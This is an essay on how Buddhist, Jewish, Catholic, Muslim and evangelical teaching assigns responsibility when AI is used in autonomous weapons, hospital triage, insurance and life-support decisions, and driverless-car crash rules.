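In an early discourse, the Buddha says, "It is intention that I call action." The word for intention is *cetanā*, and the word for action is *kamma*, or karma in Sanskrit. An act with karma brings its doer pleasant or painful results, in this life or a later one. Gethin (2004), in *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion?*, argued that Indian Buddhist thinkers judged an act only by the quality of the intention behind it. Killing by accident therefore carries no karma of killing. Jains, by contrast, believe that even accidentally treading on an insect has karmic effects, as the scholar Peter Harvey notes in *Buddhism and International Humanitarian Law* (Bartles-Smith, Crosby and colleagues, 2024), a collection from a Red Cross project.

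The Theravāda commentators defined killing as a kind of intention, provided that it leads to an effort that ends a life. In Gethin's translation, they set five conditions: there must be a living being; the killer must perceive it as living, intend to kill it and act on that intention; and the being must die as a result. If any condition is missing, the act is not a complete killing, though it may still be wrong. A sniper who misses has not killed, and in this sense neither has a careful driver who fatally hits a pedestrian in fog.

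The same passage lists six means of killing: acting in person, giving orders, and using missiles, stationary devices, magical spells or psychic power. Stationary devices include traps and pitfalls, so a killer need not be present when the victim dies.

### The officer and the pit

Suppose an officer sends an autonomous weapon to circle over a valley for six hours and attack any armed man it detects. She then goes to bed. In the fourth hour the weapon kills a man she never saw.

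Four of the conditions are clearly met. The man was alive, he died as a result of the launch, the launch was the officer's act, and she intended armed men to die. Only perception is in doubt, because she never perceived this particular man.

The monastic code's ruling on pit traps removes most of that doubt. The code expels any monk who intentionally kills a human being. Its early case law, included in dhamma.gift's translation of the *Vinaya Piṭaka*, describes a monk who digs a pit, thinking that whatever falls into it will die. If a person falls in and dies, the monk faces expulsion, just as if he had used a knife. He need not know who the victim will be, or even that it will be a human. By this reasoning, the officer has killed the man in the valley.

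Unlike a pit, an autonomous weapon selects its target, so one might instead compare it to a soldier under orders. Both comparisons lead to the same judgment when the weapon works as intended, because a monk who orders a killing is also guilty of it.

The comparison does matter if the officer changes her mind. A monk who regrets his order but says nothing is still guilty when the victim dies. If he says "Don't kill them" and the other monk kills them anyway, only the other monk is guilty. The commentary is stricter about pits. A digger who repents must fill the hole so thoroughly that nobody could even stumble in it. If jamming has cut the link to the officer's weapon, her order to stop cannot reach it. The weapon is then more like an open pit than a disobedient monk, and she remains responsible.

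### When the weapon kills the wrong person

If a monk orders the death of one man and his agent mistakenly kills someone else, only the agent is guilty of the killing under the monastic code. The monk is guilty of a lesser offence for giving the order. Harvey reports the same division of responsibility under the first precept for laypeople, which prohibits killing.

This rule assumes an agent with a mind of his own, so it is a poor guide to machines. Applied to a weapon, it would create a responsibility gap, because it would clear the officer and attribute the killing to the machine, which has no intention and can commit no offence.

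Other cases in the code and its commentary involve no agent. A monk who shoots one man, believing him to be another, is guilty because he meant to kill the person he aimed at. If his arrow misses and hits a bystander, he is not guilty of intentionally killing the bystander. In another case, a monk sees a goat lying down and returns in the dark to kill it, but a man has since lain down in the same spot, and the monk kills him. The monk is guilty of killing a human being because he meant to kill the living thing in front of him.

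These cases suggest a distinction between a wrong classification and a malfunction. If the weapon mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, the officer's position resembles that of the monk with the goat, because she launched it to kill whatever matched a pattern and the farmer matched it. If a broken wing drops the weapon on a house, the deaths are more like that of the bystander hit by a stray arrow.

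Sparrow's learning weapon, which kills soldiers who have surrendered, is harder to classify. If the weapon taught itself a pattern the officer never chose, she did not intend those deaths, but she may still have been careless. In another case in the code, monks throw a stone off a mountain for fun and kill a cowherd. They are not expelled, but the Buddha makes throwing stones for fun a minor offence. Harvey thinks reckless carelessness includes its own kind of bad intention.

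A Buddhist can therefore accept that some wrongful deaths have no killer in the full sense, even though somebody was at fault. This is easier to accept in a theory of karma than in a court, because karma concerns how an act affects the person who commits it, not how to compensate the farmer's family.

### The programmer and the state

In a short conference paper from Sri Lanka, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Buddhist Thought*, Karunathilaka (2026) assigns responsibility to the people who designed, authorised and deployed a harmful system. The five conditions help to distinguish between these people. A programmer who writes software to find and kill people intends deaths in general, as the digger of the pit does. A programmer who wrote image-recognition software for farm drones had no such intention, even if an army later bought the software.

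Many programmers build something for a purpose other than killing but know that it could kill. Early commentators disagreed about a similar case, in which a monk digs a hole for an innocent reason and briefly thinks that someone could die in it. The standard commentary sides with those who judge him only by his purpose in digging. On that view, foreseeing a death is not enough to make someone a killer.

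A person's blame for a killing does not shrink because others contributed to it. A Theravāda commentary available on tipitaka.theravada.su counts killings by the number of killers as well as the number of victims. If an officer and a programmer both intentionally bring about one man's death, there are two killings, and each person is fully responsible for one.

The programmer may also face an objection that the officer does not. According to the ICRC's *Buddhist Guidance and Support for Armed Forces*, the Buddha condemned the weapons trade as a livelihood but not soldiering. A Buddhist engineer at an arms company would then have a reason to resign even if its weapons were never used.

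A state has no mind, so it cannot have *cetanā* (intention). The karma belongs to the ministers and generals who approve the weapon's use. The commentators give the example of a king who smiles as he orders a thief's execution. He intends the killing, even though someone else carries it out. The officer cannot pass her responsibility up to the minister either, because in Harvey's account obeying an order is no excuse. Whether the state owes damages is a legal question outside the theory of karma.

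### Can a calm mind limit the harm?

Buddhists have written much about preventing war but little about how to fight one. Bartles-Smith, who leads the Red Cross project, explains that their reluctance to legitimise war has generally kept them from developing clear just war rules. The project therefore draws on Buddhist teaching about motives and self-control and compares it with the law of war.

In the ICRC guide, which he also wrote, Bartles-Smith accepts that combatants will probably break the first precept but asks them to keep reaffirming it. He recommends meditation and, where possible, capturing enemies instead of killing them. He argues that soldiers who use force with compassion are more heedful and aim it better. Harvey likewise expects calm, mindful soldiers to be less likely to kill the wounded or fire carelessly. He adds that they harm themselves less, because anger and hatred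 worsen the karma of killing.

The guide does not mention autonomous weapons, but its reasoning applies to them. A machine feels no fear or anger, two of the states meditation is meant to control, but it also has no compassion that might lead it to hold fire. A calm officer can choose a small area and a short time limit before the launch. After that, her state of mind can affect what happens in the valley only if she is watching and can intervene.

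The commentators considered a killing less serious when it took less effort and involved milder greed, hatred or delusion. Launching a drone takes little effort, and the officer may feel no hatred, so the machine might seem to lighten her karma. But Gethin suggests that killing casually, without a thought for the victim, may be a sign of deep-rooted defilements. Harvey cites an old comparison with a man who picks up a red-hot iron ball and is burned worse if he does not know it is hot. An officer who regards a strike as routine data processing may be in the same position.

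Scholars also dispute whether anyone can kill out of compassion. They argue about a case in which monks who pitied a sick companion praised death to him, and he died. The Buddha ruled that they had committed the offence of killing. Damien Keown took the ruling to mean that a good motive does not excuse an intention to cause death. Gethin replied that, for the Theravāda commentators, compassion is never present at the decisive moment, because the intention to kill always involves aversion. In *On Compassionate Killing and the Abhidhamma’s “Psychological Ethics”*, Keown (2016) defended his reading and argued that the case exposes problems in the commentators' psychology.

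Some texts of Mahāyāna Buddhism, the main form in East Asia and Tibet, allow compassionate killing. In the best-known story, which Harvey retells, the Buddha in a past life is a ship's captain who learns that a thief plans to murder 500 passengers. He kills the thief to save them and to spare the thief the karma of mass murder, although he expects to suffer in hell for it. A defender of autonomous weapons could cite this story on behalf of an officer protecting a town, but unlike the captain, who knew what the thief was about to do, the officer knows nothing about the man her weapon will target.

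### Soka Gakkai International's case for a ban

A committee of leaders of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a lay movement in the tradition of the thirteenth-century Japanese priest Nichiren, published *Autonomous Weapons Systems* on 23 July 2026, before the CCW's review conference. The committee called for a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons and, above all, to ban those designed to select and attack people. The Harpy drone, which targets radars, would presumably be regulated rather than banned. SGI does not speak for all Buddhists, or even for all of Nichiren's followers.

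Their main argument is based on the dignity of life, a principle they consider central to their Buddhism. They say that autonomous weapons reduce the people they attack to "data", and that this trivialises both killing and the suffering of war. The argument concerns how the attacker treats the victim, so it would hold even if every strike hit a lawful target.

The committee also drew on Daisaku Ikeda, the movement's president, who died in 2023. In 2019 Ikeda warned of an "ethical disconnect" between those who start an attack and the fighting itself. He asked whether anyone would still hesitate on recognising an enemy's humanity, and whether anyone would feel remorse afterwards. Both questions resemble the Red Cross project's concern with the soldier's mind.

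In 2014, however, Ikeda had said that robotic weapons go on killing "without the intervention of human will". The Theravāda rules suggest instead that the officer exercises her will when she launches the weapon, just as the digger does when digging the pit, and that this makes her responsible. Ikeda's point about remorse still holds, because someone who never learns whom she killed has little occasion to regret it.

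The committee asked governments that praise the precision of autonomous weapons whether they would accept the use of such weapons against their own people. Few would, but few would accept the use of artillery against their people either, so the question is more an objection to war in general than to autonomy. It does not rebut the claim that a more precise weapon would kill fewer civilians.

### Scholars on Buddhism and AI

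Buddhist leaders joined leaders of other faiths in signing the Rome Call in Hiroshima in 2024, but it is a general statement on AI. Individual scholars have gone further than religious bodies, though weapons are seldom their main subject. Cheab and Chhem's book from Cambodia (2025) includes chapters on whether AI can be morally responsible and on *cetanā* as a basis for designing it. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), Peter Hershock worries mainly about how digital systems affect human attention and freedom. Karunathilaka briefly discusses autonomous weapons, concluding that they conflict with the first precept and that Buddhist teaching supports calls for human oversight.

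These scholars disagree about whether machines must remain tools. Karunathilaka classifies AI as purely physical, without the consciousness that intention requires. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), is more open to machines with ethical qualities of their own, and proposes "machine enlightenment" as an ideal for their designers. Buddhists deny that humans have a permanent self, so lacking one cannot disqualify a machine from moral responsibility. Karunathilaka's conclusion depends on the claim that no conscious mental events occur in a machine. If that claim proved false, the weapon could share the guilt, but the officer who launched it would still be responsible for giving the order.

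## What may medical AI decide about patients?

Religious authorities accept AI in hospitals much more readily than in war, mainly because medical programs are meant to help the people they assess, and all five traditions regard healing as a good. Authorities are more cautious when a program is used to choose between patients, refuse payment for care or help end life support. Only the Catholic Church has said much about medical AI itself. For the other traditions, the most useful texts are often older rulings about doctors, scarce medicines and ventilators.

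### Diagnosis and treatment

*Antiqua et Nova*, from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and culture, sees "immense potential" in AI that assists diagnosis, offers new treatments and brings care to isolated people. But it says treatment decisions "should never be delegated to AI", because responsibility for patients is at the heart of a doctor's profession. In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2025) told a congress on AI and medicine that technology must not detract from the relationship between patients and those who care for them. *Leo XIV* (Esparza, 2025) reports that, a month before that message, the pope told Latin American doctors that an algorithm cannot replace "a gesture of closeness or a word of consolation".

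Leo's reason applies more to some kinds of medicine than to others. Most patients never meet the pathologist who examines their biopsy, so using a program to examine the slides doesn't deprive them of a relationship.

The word "never" also needs interpretation. Catholic hospitals routinely implant defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock without consulting anyone. The rule makes sense if it is read as letting a machine carry out a plan that a responsible doctor has approved for a particular patient, with that patient's consent, which a weapon's targets do not give.

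In Jewish law, the duty to save life (*pikuach nefesh*) overrides every commandment except those against murder, idolatry and forbidden sexual relations. Leviticus 19:16 also forbids standing idly by when another person's life is in danger. *AI in Medicine*, an article in the Orthodox magazine *Jewish Action*, therefore asks whether the law might even oblige doctors to use AI. If a program finds cancers that radiologists miss, a hospital that can afford it but doesn't use it may be standing idly by.

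The Talmud has a precedent for conflicting medical advice. A sick person who says he must eat on Yom Kippur, the annual fast, may do so even if a doctor thinks he can fast safely. If the doctor says the patient must eat, he must, even if he wants to fast. In both cases, the warning of danger prevails. By analogy, a doctor who sees nothing on a scan should look again when a reliable program marks a tumour, and should pursue her own suspicion even when the program finds nothing. The analogy is weaker when acting on the warning is itself dangerous, as with a biopsy deep in the brain.

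Orthodox rabbis seem to have published few rulings on such cases. In *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, Grossman (2024) knew of no large body of rabbinic literature on AI and recommended Nevins's 2019 Conservative responsum to the readers of an Orthodox journal. YUTorah's *Medical Ethics* (2022), a class by Rabbi Torczyner, discusses who is liable for an AI's error and whether a doctor may follow her own opinion over the program's recommendation.

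An old Islamic rule about liability bears on both questions. According to a saying of the Prophet in Abu Dawud's collection, anyone who practises medicine without being known for it is liable for the harm. Classical jurists generally exempted a competent doctor who had permission to treat the patient and followed the rules of the craft, even if the patient died. In 2004 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy listed the cases in which a doctor must pay compensation, including ignorance of the relevant branch of medicine, practising without a licence, and an error that the doctor's peers would not make.

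A program has no legal capacity, so it cannot be the unqualified healer, but the doctor who relies on it can be. A family doctor who cannot read a brain scan is working outside her competence if she treats a patient on a program's reading alone. Official approval of the program helps her, since it works somewhat like a licence. US regulators had approved more than 1,400 devices that use AI by the end of 2025, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Health Progress' *From Principles to Policy* (2026). But a device that its makers tested on adults may be unreliable for a newborn.

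The academy's rule about peers may one day count against doctors who avoid AI. Once most radiologists check their readings with a program, missing a tumour the program would have caught could become an error that peers would not make. The aims of Islamic law support the same conclusion. Jurists traditionally name five things that the law protects (religion, life, intellect, lineage and property), and a more accurate diagnosis protects life. This reasoning fits the academy's 2025 condition that AI must bring benefit. The test proposed by AbuTaleb and colleagues would favour a program whose behaviour stays fixed over one that keeps learning on the ward.

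Evangelicals are similarly welcoming. In the medical article of the ERLC's 2019 statement, the signatories called advances in medical AI an expression of God's common grace, his kindness to believers and unbelievers alike. They expected AI to improve diagnosis and treatment.

Buddhist texts discuss the carer more than the tools. In the monastic code, the Buddha tells his monks that a good nurse can prepare medicine, knows what helps and what harms, acts from goodwill and not for gain, is not squeamish, and can encourage the patient with teaching. A program may be able to identify what helps and what harms, and it is not squeamish. But if Karunathilaka is right that machines have no conscious mind, a program has no goodwill, so on this account it can only assist a nurse.

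### Rules in Catholic hospitals

Leo's encyclical mentions health care only briefly, so Catholic hospitals have had to derive rules from its general principles and from *Antiqua et Nova*. Becket Gremmels, who oversees ethics at CommonSpirit Health, a large American hospital system, applies the encyclical's section on war to medicine. In Catholic Health World's *Pope Leo XIV’s recent encyclical* (2026), he concludes that only humans should judge other humans or have power over their life and death, and that hospitals, like armies, need a clear chain of accountability.

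The comparison with war works well for accountability but less well for a ban on machine decisions. Holding fire leaves the target alive, whereas a patient in intensive care may die before anyone approves the machine's decision.

*Putting Ethics Into Practice* (Daly, 2026) sets out seven norms agreed on at a Catholic conference at Boston College in March 2026. Most concern the effects of AI on patients, staff, access to care and the environment. Under the one norm about decisions, humans must remain accountable for all actions in health care, and professionals should not delegate moral responsibility to algorithms. Daly, a moral theologian, thinks such norms are "largely impotent" unless hospitals write them into job descriptions, annual goals and pay reviews. He expects a chief executive to make sure somebody monitors AI if the board judges the executive partly on how patients experience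 it.

Daly also wants staff to stop calling a program "he" or "she", since this suggests that its output is a reasoned judgement and deserves the same respect as a person's. Avoiding these pronouns might reduce automation bias a little. A drawback of his pay reviews is that they reward what a hospital can measure. Patients can report that a chatbot was unhelpful, but they rarely know whether a program misjudged their chances of survival.

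Some hospital systems have committees that review the AI tools themselves. At Providence, one group evaluates clinical AI and another looks at safety, fairness, law and privacy. Health Progress reports that CommonSpirit has more than 240 AI applications and that its committee now meets every week instead of every two weeks. The committee would have to review about five applications at each meeting to cover them all once a year.

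Health Progress also asks whether a Catholic hospital could adopt a plan that the head of a large public hospital system favours. AI would read some images by itself, and radiologists would give second opinions only if it found something abnormal. A wrong diagnosis could then in effect be a decision against treatment, because if the program wrongly passes a scan as normal, no radiologist looks at it and the patient may go home untreated. *Antiqua et Nova* would seem to exclude the plan unless a doctor still assesses each patient's symptoms and can order another reading.

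### Insurance refusals

An insurer can deny a patient treatment without any doctor deciding against it. Leo XIV (2025), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, warned health managers that people could manipulate AI for economic or political reasons, so that it classified patients by the treatment they need and its cost. The Vatican's departments rejected using AI to select patients "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". The word "predominantly" leaves some room to consider cost, which any health service with a budget must do.

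In the encyclical, Leo XIV objects to systems that exclude people without the possibility of appeal, and to algorithms that select who is worthy when nobody is responsible for the judgement. He was writing about employment, credit and public services, but Fierce Healthcare's *What Pope Leo's AI encyclical could mean for healthcare* applies the passage to risk scores and the allocation of hospital resources. The passage fits insurance refusals at least as well. On Leo's principles, an insurer would have to name a person who answers for each refusal, give the reason, and let the patient challenge the refusal while treatment could still help.

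Hospitals also use AI to contest insurers' denials. CommonSpirit has a system that reviews patients' charts and drafts appeal letters, which it then sends to staff. According to Catholic Health World, Gremmels said the system can review 3,500 claims a week, while a person could review 30 to 50. If staff checked every draft as thoroughly as they used to review a claim, CommonSpirit would need at least 70 people for the work, so the checks must be lighter.

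Lighter checks are easier to defend for an appeal than for a refusal, because a mistaken appeal wastes some of the insurer's time or money, but a mistaken refusal may leave a patient without treatment. An insurer's need to protect the funds that pay for everyone's care gives it no reason to hide how it reached a decision. The US government is already testing AI for prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment) in Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for older people.

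### The triage responsa of 2020

In the spring of 2020, hospitals feared that Covid-19 would leave them without enough ventilators. Conservative Judaism's law committee approved two responsa on who should get them, both on the same day in May. Both discuss scoring systems, and although neither is about AI, it makes little moral difference whether a nurse or a computer adds up the points.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a widely used score, measures how badly six organ systems are failing. Nevins (2020), in *Triage and the Sanctity of Life*, criticised a framework that ranked patients by this score and by other illnesses likely to shorten their lives. He feared it would disadvantage old and disabled people. He objected most strongly to taking a ventilator from a patient who could recover and wanted to live, because Jewish law forbids sacrificing one life to save another.

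Nevins found several precedents. In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Yosef Teomim prioritized a patient who was certainly in danger over one who might be when medicine was scarce. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox authority of the twentieth century, prioritized a patient who could live for more than a year over one who could not. Between patients with similar prospects, he preferred whoever came first and suggested a lottery if nobody knew who had come first.

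Orthodox rabbis disagreed about moving a ventilator from one patient to another. Rabbi Menashe Klein allowed doctors to take it from a dying patient and give it to someone who could recover. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach doubted that this was allowed, though he admitted he had no clear proofs. Klapper (2020), in *Triage and Ventilators*, found that Auerbach's three paragraphs on the subject contradict themselves twice.

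In *Triage in the Time of a Pandemic*, Dorff (2020) argued that hospitals should save as many lives as possible, counting everyone who recovers enough to go home. He refused to count years of life, since that would favour the young. He argued that a ventilator belongs to the hospital, so the first patient to use it has no lasting claim to it. He wanted a triage officer who is not treating any of the patients to decide, so that doctors do not have to abandon people in their care. Dorff based this on a rabbinic story in which a besieged city may hand over a man whom the enemy has named, but Rabbi Joshua, who was directly involved, should not do it himself.

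Dorff denied that his approach means preferring one life to another. He said the patients' medical conditions determine who is more likely to survive, "not our voluntary choice". This is hard to accept, because people chose to count survival to discharge and ignore years of life. Leo XIV says that technical tools in general embody choices through what they measure and ignore.

The two rabbis nevertheless agreed on a joint ruling. Hospitals may use SOFA to direct scarce equipment towards patients who can recover. If a patient is responding to treatment, they may not take away the ventilator because somebody else is younger, healthier or more important. They may take it only if the patient cannot survive to discharge or asks to stop treatment. If they then give it to someone else, they must explain the reason fully and sensitively.

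On one point, the joint ruling protects patients more than Nevins's own responsum does. Nevins would let a hospital reassign the ventilator of someone expected to die within a year. Under the joint ruling, a patient who has six months to live but could spend them at home keeps the ventilator.

### When the doctor disagrees with the score

Suppose Anna and Ben arrive at a hospital on the same evening, and each needs the last ventilator to survive the night. A program gives Anna a 70% chance of leaving the hospital alive and Ben 55%. Ben's kidney results lowered his score, but he has been on dialysis for years, and their doctor thinks the program wrongly counted an old condition as a new organ failure.

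Catholic teaching requires a person to make the decision and allows the program only to advise. In Dorff's scheme that person is the triage officer, so the doctor should tell the officer about the dialysis rather than overrule the program at the bedside. The European Council for Fatwa and Research, a mainly Sunni body based in Dublin, told Muslim doctors in 2020 to follow their hospital's rules or, where the choice was theirs, to put urgent cases first and then consider which patient had the better prospects. None of these authorities lets the program, or the treating doctor's preference alone, settle the matter.

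Dorff and Nevins give different weight to the 15-point difference. Dorff would presumably choose Anna if the prediction still stood after the doctor's objection. Nevins might not, since Anna's and Ben's needs are equally urgent and both patients are more likely than not to recover. For patients who arrive on the same day with similar needs and prospects, he asks for a transparent and unbiased procedure. He criticised some doctors for not defining a "likely" recovery, but his own phrase "expected to recover" needs a definition too. Somebody has to choose a threshold, such as 50% or 60%, before a program can apply it.

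In *The Patient as Person* (1970), the Methodist ethicist Paul Ramsey held that doctors should first identify the patients whom a scarce treatment could help and then choose among them by lottery, because this respects their equal worth. The ERLC's signatories took a similar view of human worth, insisting that utilitarian ways of distributing health care must not override the dignity of human life. A lottery is attractive when two patients have a 70% and a 55% chance of benefiting from a ventilator. If the chances were 70% and 10%, a lottery would often waste the ventilator, unless doctors had already excluded the second patient in Ramsey's first step.

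An early Buddhist discourse describes three kinds of patient: those who will recover even without treatment, those who will die despite it, and those who will recover only if they get it. The Buddha says that medicine and nursing exist for the last kind, but that carers should look after the others as well. He was comparing patients to people who need teaching, not giving a triage rule. If the discourse were used as one, the ventilator would go to patients whose lives depend on it. Anna and Ben both qualify, so the discourse gives no basis for choosing between them, but it does require good care for whichever of them goes without.

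If the program was wrong about Ben and he dies, several people may share the blame. The developer may have ignored long-term dialysis, the hospital may have bought the program without testing it, and the officer may have dismissed the doctor's warning. Leo XIV wants it to be clear who must justify a decision and remedy the harm. This is a sound requirement for hospitals, but it does not divide the blame between them and the developers. Under the Fiqh Academy's 2004 rules, the officer's liability would depend largely on whether competent peers would have made the same error.

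The responsibility gap is less troubling here than in war because Ben dies of his illness. If everyone acted carefully, there may be no killing to attribute to anyone. A Buddhist would say the same of an officer who made an honest mistake and intended nobody's death. Ben's family would still deserve an explanation, which is difficult to give if nobody can follow how the program works. The joint rabbinic ruling requires an explanation when a hospital takes equipment away, and its reasoning seems to apply when a hospital refuses to provide equipment too. If so, the hospital should not rely on a score that it cannot explain.

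Overruling a more accurate system could itself be morally wrong. A doctor who ignores it out of pride, or because she likes Ben, puts Anna's life at risk for no good reason. A Jew could call this a failure of the duty to save life, and a Muslim jurist might find her negligent. The Vatican's rule against delegation does not excuse her for disregarding good evidence, because the same paragraph requires professionals to use all their skill and intelligence to make well-reasoned choices.

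This doctor has a specific reason, though, and the officer can check it by recalculating Ben's score without the old kidney damage. A program that is more accurate on average can still be systematically wrong about a recognisable group. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana et al., 2021) found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. A doctor who knows of such an error has a duty to speak up. If the corrected score still favours Anna and the doctor has only a hunch left, the officer has good reason to follow the score.

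### Ending life support

Suppose Anna gets the ventilator, and ten days later the program puts her chance of leaving the hospital at 3%. In 1957 Pius XII told a group of anaesthetists that doctors need not use extraordinary means to prolong life and could in some cases remove a ventilator. Catholics are taught to weigh a treatment's burdens against its benefits and to give great importance to the patient's reasonable wishes. The program's estimate helps the doctors judge the benefit, but it doesn't measure how much Anna would be willing to endure for a small chance of leaving the hospital.

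The rabbis' joint ruling allows a hospital to reassign her ventilator against her will only if she "cannot survive to discharge". A 3% chance of survival is not zero, so the officer must decide how certain a prognosis must be to meet that standard. Dorff notes that many Orthodox authorities let doctors withhold treatment but not withdraw it. Most Orthodox rabbis also require food and fluids for every patient, according to Cedars-Sinai's *AI, Ethics and Spiritual Perspectives on Modern Medicine*, though at least one prominent rabbi would forgo artificial feeding at the very end of life.

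Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 bars doctors from switching off a continuous ventilator, but it lets them use a timer to divide ventilation into separate periods and decline to start the next one. People, not the timer, decide in advance whether to renew the treatment. A program that predicted Anna's death and then switched off her ventilator would be quite different, because nobody would have made the judgement that the law requires.

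Muslim authorities have also asked for the judgement of doctors. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy allowed life support to end once specialists had established that all functions of the brain had stopped for good. A few years later, Saudi Arabia's standing fatwa committee allowed doctors not to resuscitate a patient if three competent and trustworthy specialists agreed that the case was hopeless. The specialists could consult a program, but it could hardly count as one of the three, since trustworthiness here is a quality of a person's character. If all three rely on the same program, their opinions may also not be independent.

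Buddhists would look at the doctor's intention. Damien Keown argued in *Buddhism and Bioethics* (1995) that Buddhism forbids intentional killing but does not require doctors to prolong life by every available means. A doctor who removes a ventilator because it no longer helps Anna need not intend her death. If he removes it to make her die sooner, he does intend her death, and the program's 3% figure does not change that.

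Doctors may never discover a wrong prediction at this stage. If they withdraw the ventilator because the program predicts that Anna will die, she dies, and her record seems to confirm the prediction. Developers who train the next version on such records will make it rate similar patients as even more likely to die. A hospital could test the predictions by continuing to treat some patients with very low scores who wanted this, but in a shortage each would use a ventilator that might save somebody else.

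## Whom may a driverless car put at risk?

Suppose the brakes of a driverless car fail as it approaches five people crossing the road. The car can stay on course and hit the five, swerve and hit one person on the pavement, or drive into a wall and kill its only passenger. In each case the car itself kills, whereas a hospital that gives one of two patients its last ventilator leaves the other to die of an illness. Philosophers call such cases trolley problems, after a puzzle about a runaway tram that Philippa Foot published in 1967.

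Jewish scholars have discussed most fully whom a driverless car may put at risk. They agree that nobody may murder to save himself, but they disagree about whether engineers may program a car to hit one person instead of five. Most of the religious answers come from individual scholars, but a rabbinic committee approved Nevins's 2019 responsum. A Catholic bishop helped write Germany's 2017 rules, but as a member of a government commission.

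### Redder blood and the water flask

In the Talmud, a man tells the sage Rava that the local ruler has ordered him to kill someone or die himself. Rava answers that the man must accept death, and asks why he thinks his blood is redder than the other person's. A person may not murder to save his own life, because he cannot know that it is worth more than the other person's.

Another passage seems to support the opposite conclusion. Two travellers are far from any town, and one has only enough water to save one of them. Ben Petora taught that they should share the water and die together. Rabbi Akiva ruled that the owner may drink it all, because "your life precedes the life of your fellow".

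Many authorities reconcile the two passages by distinguishing acting from doing nothing. The traveller who keeps his water does not kill his companion, who dies of thirst. Rabbi Chaim Jachter (2021), in *Self Driving Cars*, applied this distinction to a driver who must either hit a pedestrian or leave the road and die. If the road is straight, the driver may carry on and hit the pedestrian. If the road bends and he must turn the wheel to stay on it, he may not steer into the pedestrian, even though the same two lives are at stake.

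Nevins builds Rabbi Akiva's ruling into a three-step rule for driverless cars. The car should first try to avoid endangering anyone. If it must hit something, it should sacrifice property to prevent death or severe injury. If somebody may die whatever it does, it should put its own occupants first, while still slowing down or changing lanes to protect the pedestrian. It therefore should not risk its occupants' lives by swerving into a wall to save the pedestrian. Nevins does not say whether the car should hit one pedestrian to spare five, although he wants it never to kill anyone intentionally.

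The flask case supports this priority less well than it first appears, because the traveller only withholds help, while a car that protects its passenger by hitting a pedestrian kills the pedestrian. Rabbi Michael Taubes, who teaches at Yeshiva University, discusses this difference in Torah To-Go's *Illuminating the Future* (2024). He attributes the distinction to the Talmudist Chaim Soloveitchik, who concluded that a person must die rather than take a life even passively. Nevins also admits that, by Rava's logic, the car might have to sacrifice its passenger to spare the pedestrian.

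Taubes suggests another reason to protect the passenger. Someone who suddenly runs into the road endangers the people in the car, so the law of the pursuer might apply even though the runner means no harm. His precedent is the Mishnah's ruling on a fetus that threatens its mother's life during childbirth. But one of his examples is children chasing a ball, and the car endangers them far more than they endanger its passengers. If a pursuer needs no bad intention, the car is more of a pursuer than the children are.

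### The arrow

The case about numbers comes from Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish after the title of his books. A man sees an arrow flying towards a crowd. He can deflect it, but it will then kill one person who was in no danger. Sefaria's *Programing Cars to Kill* points out that the Chazon Ish died in 1953, years before Foot's puzzle. Jachter passes on a report that the question came from a taxi driver in Haifa whose brakes had failed on a hill, and who had steered away from a group of people and killed one person instead.

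The Jerusalem Talmud forbids travellers to hand over one of their group to attackers who threaten to kill them all. The rabbis disagree about whether this still holds if the attackers name the person they want. The Chazon Ish thought that deflecting an arrow away from a crowd, so that it kills one bystander instead, might be different. Handing someone over is a cruel act, even if it saves others, but he saw deflecting the arrow as a rescue in which the death is incidental. But he left the question open, noting that deflecting the arrow might be worse because the man who does it kills with his own hands, whereas the travellers leave the killing to others.

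Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg compared the arrow to a car heading for a crowd and ruled that the driver may not turn towards a bystander, however many people he would save. Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli had to rule on a real case of this kind in the early 1980s, after a building full of Israeli soldiers collapsed in Tyre, Lebanon. Most of the survivors were on the lower floors, and rescuers could reach them in time only by destroying the upper floors, which would kill the smaller group there. Yisraeli forbade it. The rescuers saved the people at the top but did not reach those below in time.

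Rabbi J. David Bleich is stricter still and would forbid a driver to turn even if the one person in the new path was going to die anyway. Jachter counts Rabbi Asher Weiss among the opponents of deflecting the arrow too, but by his own account Weiss reached no firm conclusion. Weiss thought it might be permissible to hold a shield over the crowd, so that the arrow bounced off and killed the bystander less directly.

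Jachter defends the prohibition by arguing that if people were allowed to kill one person to save five, a doctor would be allowed to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others. The comparison is imperfect, because the doctor needs the patient's body, while the man who deflects the arrow would prefer that the bystander step aside.

### A rule written months before the crash

A driver whose brakes fail has a second or two and acts largely by reflex. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, noted that human drivers have very little control in such circumstances, whereas a driverless car might be able to "decide" who suffers the harm. The car's engineers have months to plan its response and can consult whomever they like. They do not know who the victims will be, and every car of that model will follow the same instruction.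 A court may forgive a driver for panicking and can still fairly ask the engineers to explain their choice.

The advice to do nothing is also hard to apply to a driverless car. Taubes observes that such a car has no passive option, since it must work out its next move at every moment. Programming it to stay in its lane is as much a choice as programming it to swerve.

Bleich is strict about the driver, but he allows engineers to program a car in advance to save as many lives as possible. According to Jachter (2021), in *Self-Driving Cars*, Bleich relies on a ruling about floods. A farmer may not divert water from his flooded field into his neighbour's, but he may build a barrier before the flood, even though the water will then run next door. Rabbi Yosef Sprung and his colleagues at an institute that Weiss leads agree. They argue that an engineer considers only a "statistical man", whose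 chances of survival the program improves, and never actual people.

Rabbi Reiss, another authority whom Jachter cites, doubts that a rule about flood damage can be used to decide who lives. He also argues that if the farmer may not divert the water himself, he may not dig a channel that will divert it automatically.

Reiss is right that the delay changes nothing by itself, because someone who sets a trap in spring that kills a person in autumn is still a killer. The argument from statistics is better because it does not depend on the delay. Suppose a woman is equally likely to be any of the seven people in the example: the five on the crossing, the one on the pavement or the passenger. Her chance of dying is five in seven if the car stays on course and one in seven if it swerves or hits the wall. Before she knows where she will be, she has good reason to want a rule that saves the five.

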